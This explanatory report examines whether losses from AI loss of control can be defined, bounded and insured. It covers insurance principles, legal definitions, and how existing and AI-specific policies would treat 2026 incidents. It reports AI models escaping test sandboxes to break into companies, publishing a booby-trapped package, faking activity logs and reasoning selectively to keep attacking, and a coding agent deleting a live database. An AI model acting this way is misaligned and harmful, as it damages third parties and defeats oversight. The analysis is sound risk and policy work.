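# Insuring against loss of control of advanced AI: whether the losses can be defined, bounded and priced

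## How insurance works and what loss of control means

Loss-of-control insurance would pay when an advanced AI system acts outside human control and causes loss. Interest in such cover has grown with the spread of AI agents, which are programs that take a goal in ordinary language, plan how to reach it, and then run code, send messages or move money with little or no human supervision. If an agent harms people, they could bring claims against the frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) or the deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations or products). The agent could also damage the developer's or deployer's own business.

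Before an insurer can sell such a contract, it has to decide which event the contract covers. People use "loss of control" for events ranging from an agent deleting the wrong database to humanity permanently losing control over the future. An insurer would treat these very differently, for reasons that are easiest to see in a policy unrelated to AI.

### One policy, from premium to claim

Take a furniture maker who owns a workshop worth $2 million (all the figures in this example are invented). An insurer reckons that in any given year there is a 1 in 500 chance of a fire that destroys the building and a 1 in 50 chance of a small fire that costs $50,000. The expected loss is each probability multiplied by its payout, summed over the possible outcomes:

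0.002 × $2,000,000 + 0.02 × $50,000 = $5,000 a year

The insurer charges more than that, say $8,000, which is called the premium. The extra $3,000 covers staff, brokers, profit and the risk that the probabilities are wrong. The furniture maker accepts the deal because a $2 million loss would end the business. The insurer accepts it because it sells the same policy to 10,000 workshops. Its claims average $50 million a year. If the fires are independent of one another, the standard deviation is only about $9 million, so $80 million of premiums will cover the claims in almost any year.

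That depends mainly on the losses being independent. If a wildfire burns down 1,000 of the workshops in one afternoon, the insurer owes $2 billion. Insurers use the term accumulation for many policies producing claims from one underlying cause. They protect themselves by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance. A reinsurer might agree to cover the part of the losses from any single event that falls between $100 million and $1.5 billion, which is called a layer. After the wildfire, the insurer would still have to pay the first $100 million and the last $500 million.

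The peril in the furniture maker's policy is the cause of loss it covers, here fire. The trigger is the condition that must be met before the policy pays, in this case physical damage from fire at the listed address during the policy year. Exclusions remove cover for fires with certain causes, such as war or arson by the owner. The limit is the most the policy will pay, $2 million for the building. The furniture maker has also bought cover for harm to other people, with a limit of $1 million.

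In March a spark in the dust extractor burns down the furniture maker's workshop, and the smoke ruins the stock of the textile merchant next door. The furniture maker reports the fire, and the insurer sends an adjuster, who establishes what caused it, when it began, whether an exclusion applies and what rebuilding will cost. Rebuilding will cost $1.4 million, and the insurer pays under the policy's first-party cover, which is for the policyholder's own loss.

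The merchant's ruined stock, worth $1.3 million, falls under liability cover, which pays only if the furniture maker is legally responsible. Usually the merchant must show that the furniture maker was careless, for example by leaving the extractor uncleaned for years. If a court agrees, the insurer pays its $1 million limit and the furniture maker owes the remaining $300,000. Otherwise, the merchant gets nothing from this policy, even though the stock was ruined.

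*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that businesses using AI agents need both first-party and liability cover. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.) An agent that wipes its own company's records causes a first-party loss, while one that breaks into a customer's systems creates a liability if the law assigns one. The adjuster asks the same questions in either case, but an agent may not leave the kind of evidence available after a fire, such as a scorched extractor or a call to the fire brigade.

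### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance economists use a standard checklist of nine criteria, from Baruch Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, to decide whether a risk is insurable. The first five criteria are actuarial, the next two concern the market, and the last two concern society and the law.

| Criterion | What the insurer needs | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomness of loss | Losses arise by chance, at a rate somebody can estimate | If the policyholder can cause the loss or see it coming, the premium bears no relation to the risk |
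| Maximum possible loss | The worst single event stays within the insurer's means | One event beyond them bankrupts the insurer, and its other customers lose their cover too |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | When typical claims are huge, a handful of them decides the year and pooling smooths very little |
| Loss frequency | Similar losses happen often enough, across a large pool | Rare losses leave little data to price from |
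| Information asymmetry | The policyholder knows little about the risk that the insurer cannot find out | Otherwise the riskiest firms buy the most cover (adverse selection), and insured firms can grow careless unseen (moral hazard) |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers claims and costs, and customers can afford it | Too low a price ruins the insurer; too high a price leaves it without customers |
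| Acceptable limits | The maximum payout is large enough to be worth buying | A low limit leaves the customer holding the very loss it feared |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | A policy that paid for deliberate harm would encourage it |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the contract, and liability rules are reasonably settled | Without settled rules the insurer cannot tell what it will owe |

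The workshop meets all nine criteria. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies the same test to generative AI. It was written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance and reinsurance companies. Jia and colleagues report that three actuarial criteria are the hardest to meet: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. They also report unsettled law and doubts about public policy as lesser difficulties.

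On maximum loss, they reason that faulty or malicious code from an AI model could interrupt services on a massive scale, and that losses could spread quickly across many customers and several lines of insurance at once. Average losses look high because a single failure can bring regulatory fines and reputational damage. Insurers also struggle to check how risky a system is or how well its owner looks after it, because models are proprietary and can change after a company has installed them. A survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, which the Association commissioned for the study, gives some support to the worry about adverse selection. The firms that used generative AI most, and those that had already suffered severe failures with it, were the keenest to buy cover.

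The study by Jia and colleagues is a useful baseline, but they call their grading subjective and mostly consider losses from false statements, copyright infringement, biased output and security breaches. Loss of control is not among their seven categories of business risk, though an appendix reproduces an older classification by Eling that lists "rogue AI". This omission matters most for loss frequency. Data are scarce today, but Jia and colleagues expect enough claims in the medium term to price from. That is plausible for chatbots that give customers wrong answers, but insurers cannot build up a claims record for an event that, by definition, nobody recovers from.

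### What researchers mean by loss of control

The most widely used definition comes from an international expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Under the wording in its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people have lost control when at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and bringing it back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control".

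The change of wording matters to insurers. The new definition covers an episode that ends after months of ruinously expensive work, and a policy can reimburse that expense. The old definition, which describes loss of control in the strict sense, fits such an episode less well, because the way to regain control may be clear but still very expensive.

Both versions require something much more serious than ordinary misbehaviour. A chatbot that threatens a user has done something nobody intended, but its operator can switch it off. "Control incident" is a useful name for this smaller kind of event, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised bounds and people then stop it.

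The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their oversight weakens. Only the active kind looks much like an insurable event. Passive loss of control does not happen on a particular date, and the policyholder brings it about by choice, so it fails Berliner's first criterion.

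Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions of loss of control and found no consensus, even on whether lost control has to be hard to regain. They instead proposed three degrees, and placed twelve scenarios from the literature along two axes: severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

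### A ladder of four events

Persistence is the more useful axis for sorting insurance problems, because so much of a claim depends on the event being over. It gives a ladder with four rungs:

1. An agent exceeds its instructions, and its operator stops it.
2. An agent harms outsiders before anyone stops it.
3. An agent keeps running, and for weeks nobody can stop it.
4. Humans lose control for good.

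The rungs are not ordered by cost. An agent that corrupts a payment network for an hour (second rung) could easily do more damage than one that hides on rented computers for a month (third rung).

Events on the first rung are already familiar. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and scores each case for overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and deception. Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five of those the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. That is reassuring for safety and would also help a claims adjuster, who would want to read those logs.

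The second rung followed in July 2026, when AI models under test at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages since May, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The case still falls short of the third rung, because those weeks passed without the people in charge of the response understanding what was happening. When a security alert on 19 July led them to investigate, they began shutting down the test runs the same day. Some specialists reject the language of rogue AI here. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security firm SentinelOne, calls the episode negligence in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). He may be right, but the event would still belong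 on the ladder, and it would still matter to an insurer because negligence is the usual ground for a liability claim.

The third rung has no known case. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on technological risks, describes in the same article how one might happen. An agent rents or steals computing power from an outside provider and runs itself there. Its developer can no longer switch it off, and whoever is paying for the machines may not know it is there. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of this kind of danger inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the means and a reason to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents keep working on their own without any human knowing.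 Even so, Sourbut's October essay *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, and by early December no public report had described one. The fourth rung has not occurred either.

Experts disagree about how likely the more severe outcomes are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. In February, the report judged that agents could not yet work autonomously for long enough, and that the relevant behaviour had appeared only in rudimentary forms in laboratories. Part of that assessment is now out of date, because the July break-in ran for days against a live company.

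*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality of the evidence, which concerns models released up to mid-2025, and does not mean that the probability is low. In discussing monitoring, the paper also warns that in the most severe scenarios people may be unable to detect the incident, attribute it to a system or recover from it. This is more troubling for anyone drafting a policy, because an incident must be detected and attributed before the amount of a claim can be argued.

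Whether losses can be insured therefore has to be judged separately for each rung. On the first, losses are likely to be frequent, mostly modest and mostly the policyholder's own. They resemble the business risks that Jia and colleagues studied, and the insurer's main difficulty is finding out how carefully a firm runs its agents. On the second rung, outsiders have claims, so the insurer also has to work out which company is legally responsible and how many of its own customers depend on the same faulty model. On the third, the loss also keeps growing while the adjuster tries to measure it. The workshop fire was out by morning, but nobody can say when this kind of event will end, and the agent may be damaging other policyholders in the meantime.

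Even people in the AI insurance business do not propose ordinary insurance for the most severe losses. Trout and colleagues, some of whom have a commercial interest in AI insurance, warn that AI agents are becoming harder to insure. They think cover with limits in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030, but only if insurers work together to build what the market lacks. They still put loss-of-control scenarios among the risks that will need purpose-built institutions, possibly including government backing.

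Such institutions could pay for a permanent loss of control only if banks, courts and claimants survived it. Extinction would leave no one to pay or receive a claim. Its payout in the workshop formula is therefore zero, so it adds nothing to the premium, whatever its probability, and even an accurate price for AI insurance could not be used to estimate that probability.

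## What current policies would pay when an AI acts on its own

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google left their test environments and entered other companies' systems, and a coding agent deleted the database of a small software firm called PocketOS. Insurers wrote most current policies with human hackers and mistakes by people in mind. Whether such a policy would pay for something an AI did on its own often depends on two or three words in its wording.

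### How models got out of four companies' tests

All four developers were testing how well their models could break into computers. In these tests, the developer gives a model a practice target inside a sealed-off environment, or sandbox. OpenAI and Anthropic had also turned off some of the safeguards they put on released models, to measure the models' full ability.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI reconstructed in a technical report, went furthest. The agents had no direct internet access and could download software only through an internal package store. From 8 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that store to reach the internet, where they looked for Hugging Face material that might help them solve the test. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could read them. Over the next three days agents ran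 their own code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They also got into four accounts on four other services, according to an update to OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI suffered damage too. The agents' traffic knocked the package store offline on 4 July, and on 19 July agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's clusters, which the company had to rebuild.

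The news led Anthropic to search its own test records. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and added a fourth case in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four cases, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

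- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four separate runs the model attacked the real one. It took credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database.
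- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third parties in January after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found this case only in August.

Two of the first three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

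Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger hints that the target was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The change matters to insurers because liability policies have covered ordinary human errors, such as a misconfigured test, for decades, but it is not clear that a model's recklessness is anyone's error.

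Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's tests, also tested models for Meta and Google. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service, and said the model had internet access because of a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems.

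Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google said, in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), that the model stopped each time it realised the company was real. Irregular attributed both developers' incidents to the problem Anthropic had found. One supplier's mistake therefore led to break-ins by three developers' models, which is a small-scale case of accumulation.

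### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An agent from the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the company's staging environment, a practice copy of its systems. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it "in a single API call". The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

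Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, explained what happened in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token (a long string that works like a password) on the user's machine. The token opened the whole account, far more than the work required. Railway's website allowed customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent instead sent its command to an older interface that deleted at once. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway later recovered the data.

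### The Hugging Face break-in under four ordinary policies

A technology company in the United States would typically hold some version of these four policies:

| Policy | What it is for | Words that decide an AI claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | The policyholder's costs after an attack on its computers, and claims by people whose data it held | "Unauthorised access"; in some policies, "system failure" |
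| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Claims that the policyholder's technology or services failed a customer | "Error or omission"; services "for others" |
| General liability | Injury to outsiders and damage to their property | "Bodily injury"; "tangible property" |
| Crime | Theft of the policyholder's money, securities or goods | "Fraudulent"; "direct" loss |

Suppose that Hugging Face and OpenAI each held typical versions of all four policies. Hugging Face's claim under its own cyber policy looks strong. The agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter systems that Hugging Face had not opened to them, which is unauthorised access on any natural reading. The policy would usually pay for investigators, lawyers, repairs and any income lost while systems were down. An insurer that wanted to deny the claim might point to a definition that requires a "person" or "third party"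 to gain the access. Hugging Face could answer that OpenAI is a third party and had started the agents. That answer would be much weaker for an event on the third rung, where an agent keeps running after its developer can no longer stop it.

Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies in August and adapting the language to AI systems that do more by themselves. Companies were struggling with whether such a system fits the usual definition of an attacker, and with who is liable for the losses it causes. Ryan Kratz, head of cyber in North America at MSIG USA, said that insurers would have to "continually review policy language". These changes may not help policyholders, because an insurer can clarify the definition of "attacker" by either including AI agents or excluding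 them.

OpenAI would find it harder to claim for its own damage. It had started the agents, set them a hacking task and given them a shared credential for the package store. At first the agents used that credential as issued to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI says required no hacking. Later they exploited flaws to become administrators. An adjuster would have to search two months of logs for the point at which the access became unauthorised, then separate the costs that arose before it from those that arose after. OpenAI also stopped all work on the research model that was mainly responsible. That may have cost more than the repairs, but cyber policies do not usually pay for abandoned research.

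If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI might claim on its technology E&O policy. But this kind of policy covers mistakes in work done for customers, and OpenAI was testing its own model for its own purposes and was itself a customer of Hugging Face. The liability part of OpenAI's cyber policy is more likely to pay, because many such policies cover a security failure that lets the policyholder's computers attack someone else's.

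Irregular's position is closer to the textbook E&O claim because it was providing a service to clients, a setting was wrong, and outsiders were harmed. Its insurer could still argue that fault was shared, since Anthropic attributed the open connection in July to a misunderstanding between the two firms. The insurer could also cite the September diagnosis that the models behaved badly once they were out, though Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

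General liability would almost certainly pay nothing unless the AI caused physical damage or injury, for example by opening the wrong valve or driving a delivery robot into someone. The standard American form covers damage to tangible property, and its definition of tangible property excludes electronic data.

A crime policy would not pay Hugging Face either, because the agents took code and data, and these policies mainly cover money, securities and goods. Mythos 5 came closer to causing a loss of that kind. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, but failed. Had it succeeded, the owner would have lost money to software rather than to a human thief, and the insurer could have disputed whether software can act fraudulently.

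Any claims from these break-ins would probably have been small. Rooprai and Saini note that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta caused no reported damage, so the bills would mostly have been for investigation and clean-up.

### When there is no attacker

If PocketOS's cyber policy paid only for unauthorised access or malicious code, the insurer would have a good argument for paying nothing. The agent was working for the company, the token was genuine, and Railway's system ran the command as it would have run any other. PocketOS could reply that permission to work on a practice copy does not include permission to use any token the agent finds, just as employers argue when staff log in with a colleague's password. But PocketOS had put both the agent and the token on the same machine, and an arbitrator could plausibly side with the insurer.

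Many cyber policies also cover "system failure", an unplanned outage that no attacker caused. With this cover, PocketOS could claim for lost income and for restoring the data, usually after a waiting period of several hours. But the database was on Railway's computers, so the cover would have to extend to suppliers. The insurer could also argue that Railway's system had not failed, since it did exactly what the command specified.

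PocketOS's customers also had losses. Crane wrote that some of them "literally cannot operate their businesses without us", and a rental firm that lost bookings could accuse PocketOS of failing to deliver its service. Technology E&O fits this claim well. PocketOS's lawyers could describe the error without mentioning AI, by saying that somebody left a token for the whole account on a machine where other software could read it. The policy would pay for the rental firms' losses but not for PocketOS's own lost income. PocketOS's general liability policy would again not pay because data is not tangible property, and its crime policy would not pay because nobody took anything.

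Cases with a real attacker can raise the same difficulty. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent that reads the text carries them out. The attacker may never log in to anything. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt injection as its example of a claim that depends on contested wording, because it is unclear whether sending text to an AI system counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System".

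### Silent coverage and the exclusions that remove it

An E&O policy that paid PocketOS's customers would be providing silent coverage, which is exposure under a policy that neither names nor excludes the peril. The insurer would owe money for the actions of AI agents without having charged for that risk. The NotPetya malware of 2017 drew attention to the same problem with cyber losses, which were hidden in policies not written for them. Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, then required property reinsurance contracts to expressly cover or exclude such losses by 2020. Leung and colleagues see AI following the same course, with some insurers naming it and others excluding it.

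The best-known exclusions come from Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. Since 1 January 2026, insurers that use its forms have been able to add either of two generative-AI exclusions to a general liability policy. CG 40 47 applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 applies only to personal and advertising injury.

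The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in late 2025 with PC 51380, an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering errors and omissions (E&O), directors' and officers' liability, and fiduciary liability (for people who manage other people's money, such as pension trustees). A separate Berkley exclusion applies to general liability and other lines, and bars claims over the use, deployment or development of AI.

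The widely discussed CG 40 47 would have made little difference to coverage of the 2026 incidents, because general liability policies would not have paid for stolen or deleted data anyway. It matters more for agents that control machinery. PC 51380 is a bigger problem for a company like PocketOS, because it removes AI coverage from the one policy that fitted its customers' claims.

The scope of the Verisk exclusions depends on how courts read the phrase "arising out of". If a property manager's AI agent writes a faulty work order, and a plumber follows it and floods three flats, the insurer would argue that the damage arose out of generative AI. Many American courts have read the phrase to require only a loose causal link, which supports that argument. The property manager would respond that the flood arose out of plumbing, and would be helped by courts' tendency to read exclusions narrowly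 and resolve unclear wording against the insurer that chose it.

On the broad reading, an office that uses AI for its paperwork could lose cover for accidents that people wouldn't normally call AI accidents. Leung and colleagues judged that the published Verisk wording directly applies to only three of the 55 threats in their study, but they expect it to apply more widely in practice.

### Policies written for AI

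A small market sells affirmative coverage, which names the peril and states the terms on which the policy pays. Leung and colleagues collected the public details of these products, including the four below:

| Product | Published limit | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armilla AI Liability | $25 million | Liability for errors by an AI model and failures by an AI agent |
| AIUC AI Liability | $50 million | Liability for an agent's false output, copyright infringement or data leaks |
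| Munich Re aiSure | Set for each guarantee | An AI product performing worse than its vendor promised |
| Apollo ibott | None listed | Liability for autonomous systems, including self-driving vehicles |

The oldest of these, aiSure, has operated since 2018 and covers autonomous action least. The vendor of an AI product guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. This works well for a fraud detector that gradually loses accuracy. But an agent that breaks into a stranger's network to complete its task may still meet the guaranteed level of performance, and then the guarantee would pay nothing.

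Apollo, which runs a syndicate at Lloyd's, insures machines that act by themselves. Its most visible business is in autonomous vehicles. In March 2026, Apollo and the broker Marsh announced an insurance programme for Uber's autonomous ride-hailing. Apollo also advertises cover for software agents, but its experience with car crashes may be of limited use for insuring against something like the Hugging Face break-in, because a crash leaves physical damage at a known place and time.

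Armilla and AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works) come closest to covering agents that exceed their instructions. Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer and raised the limit to its present level in January 2026. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own safety standard. Both are liability policies, so PocketOS's customers could benefit from them, but PocketOS would need other cover for its own lost income. A company with several policies may also find its insurers arguing over who pays first because, as Leung and colleagues point out, one incident can be a cyber event, an agent failure and an excluded general liability event at the same time.

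### What insurers say about 55 threats

In the same study, Leung and colleagues, who report no financial interest in any of the insurers, tried to map the whole market as of May 2026. They paired each of 55 threats from published catalogues of AI security risks with each of 26 insurance products: 14 that name AI, six ordinary lines such as cyber and crime, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded all 1,430 pairs from public material. Language models helped them find sources and check consistency, but people made the decisions. Where the coders still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

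Of the 1,430 pairs, 969 (about two-thirds) had no public position. Of the other 461, 243 (52.7%) were coded as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded.

Leung and colleagues call that slim majority an upper bound, because the coders counted a peril as covered if an insurer's product page named it, whatever the contract might say. They expect that a recount from actual contracts would find substantially less cover. The total also depends heavily on two products, since AIUC's policy and an AI endorsement from the cyber insurer Coalition account for 85 of the 243 affirmative codes.

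Even a long list of covered threats may not reflect what happens most. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared the threats with 3,054 public reports of AI incidents. Gradual loss of accuracy ("model drift") had seven affirmative codes and no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three codes. No product in the study covers the failure of one widely used model across many insurers' customers at once.

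Five products are coded as affirmative in the "rogue agents" row: Armilla, AIUC, Apollo, the Coalition endorsement and a policy from Testudo, a newer firm. Technology E&O and directors' and officers' liability are coded as silent. Both Berkley exclusions apply, as do exclusions aimed at architects and engineers. The other 16 entries are blank, including those for standard cyber, crime and aiSure. A blank means only that the coders found no public position, so it does not show that an insurer would refuse to pay.

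The row for "tool misuse / excessive agency" is similar, except that standard cyber insurance is coded as affirmative, meaning that insurers publicly offer cover. That is hard to reconcile with the trouble PocketOS would have had proving unauthorised access, and it shows that insurers' public claims may differ greatly from their contracts. The PocketOS agent misused a tool but could just as well be called rogue, so the same deletion could also fall under the row for rogue agents, where cyber insurers have said nothing about cover.

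## Writing a definition that can trigger payment

A policy covering loss of control could avoid arguments over labels by defining the event directly. A claims adjuster, and perhaps later a judge, would have to be able to apply the definition using only logs, invoices and witnesses.

### Why the research definition fails in a contract

Researchers define loss of control to decide what to study and prevent. Their older wording, which requires "no clear path to regaining control", still appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and even in the glossary of Trout and colleagues, who write for insurers.

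One difficulty is that control is a matter of degree. OpenAI could have shut down its test agents weeks before it did, but it did not understand what they were doing. Whether it was in control during those weeks depends on whether control requires only the ability to shut the agents down or also knowing when to do so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that existing work often does not define control or explain what being in control would mean. The phrase "outside of anyone's control" would also require a policyholder to show that no cloud provider, network operator or government could have stopped the system either.

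"No clear path" is also a forecast. Suppose an agent escapes and its developer, seeing no way to stop it, files a claim. Five weeks later, while the insurer is investigating, the developer's engineers find a way to contain the agent. The insurer can now argue that a path existed all along. The developer would have damaged its own claim by containing the agent, so this wording creates a bad incentive.

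The newer wording, under which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", helps only a little. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases a taxonomy for emergency responders on the difference between those two conditions, which makes sense for planning because responders should act differently in each. But a contract needs a dollar figure for "extremely costly", and a judgment that regaining control is "impossible" is still a forecast.

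Marine insurers face a similar problem when a government seizes a ship, because nobody knows whether the owner will get it back. Standard London war-risk clauses treat the ship as lost once the owner has been without it for 12 months in a row, so the insurer doesn't have to predict whether it will be returned. The parties often agree a shorter period. An AI policy could similarly treat control as lost after a continuous period without it, measured in hours or days instead of months.

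### What the new laws define

Legislators have come closer than researchers to a definition with numbers in it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, the incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

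- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The law includes intangible property, so deleted data could count toward the billion dollars, although it would not qualify as damage under a general liability policy.

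These numbers describe a risk that developers assess in advance. The law uses the term "critical safety incident" for events that have already happened, and a developer must report one to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event. The first is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and the second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The third is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

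SB 53 does not define "loss of control". In practice, whether a developer has to report depends on whether someone was injured. That may be acceptable for a reporting duty, but an insurer that copied the phrase into a policy would leave its meaning to the first court to hear a disputed claim.

The Hugging Face break-in has already tested this wording. In August a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says one reason is that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only where the evaluation was meant to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI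 was testing hacking.

A simpler explanation is that nobody was hurt and the losses were far below a billion dollars. The deception category is more open to dispute. Later in August, METR investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. People can disagree about whether that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and an insurer using those words would have to argue about it with its own customer. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

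The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the definitions in its amending bill match those in California's SB 53 almost word for word. The bill sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and does not count a fall in share value as property damage. Insurers would want the same rule, because news of an escape that caused no damage could still cut a developer's market value by billions.

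Two law firms describe the final New York definition differently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as the same. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes an extra condition, that the model must evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the bill, those words apply only to deception. If Wiley is right, the definition is partly circular, because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of an increase in catastrophic risk. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

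Neither the California law nor the New York bill requires an official to rule publicly on whether an event was a critical safety incident, so a policy cannot rely on such a ruling to trigger payment. Both keep incident reports out of public records, and the agencies will publish only anonymised summaries once a year. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, but insurers would benefit only if some of it reached them too.

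The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to meet their duties under the AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. This is more useful to an insurer because it breaks control into three abilities that somebody could test separately. Shutdown is the easiest to test because a person gives the order and the model either stops or keeps running. But "reliably" is a matter of degree, and the definition again describes a risk to assess without specifying a loss or a date.

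Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the Code also agree that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A policy could include the same provision, so that a developer does not delay telling its insurer for fear that a claimant's lawyer will use the report against it.

### Insurers' definitions and Trout's "Critical AI Occurrence"

Insurers have mostly defined AI itself, which establishes what software a policy concerns but not what has to go wrong before it pays. The Verisk exclusions describe generative AI as a machine-based learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Trout and colleagues consider this workable for an exclusion, but object that it does not distinguish programs that answer a question and then wait from agents that carry out plans over long periods.

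Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB use a broader definition. Michael von Gablenz, who heads their AI insurance team, gives it in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026) as "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous action". On its face, that includes a spam filter or a simple sales forecast. Such breadth helps the customer in a policy that grants cover, but it would help the insurer in an exclusion.

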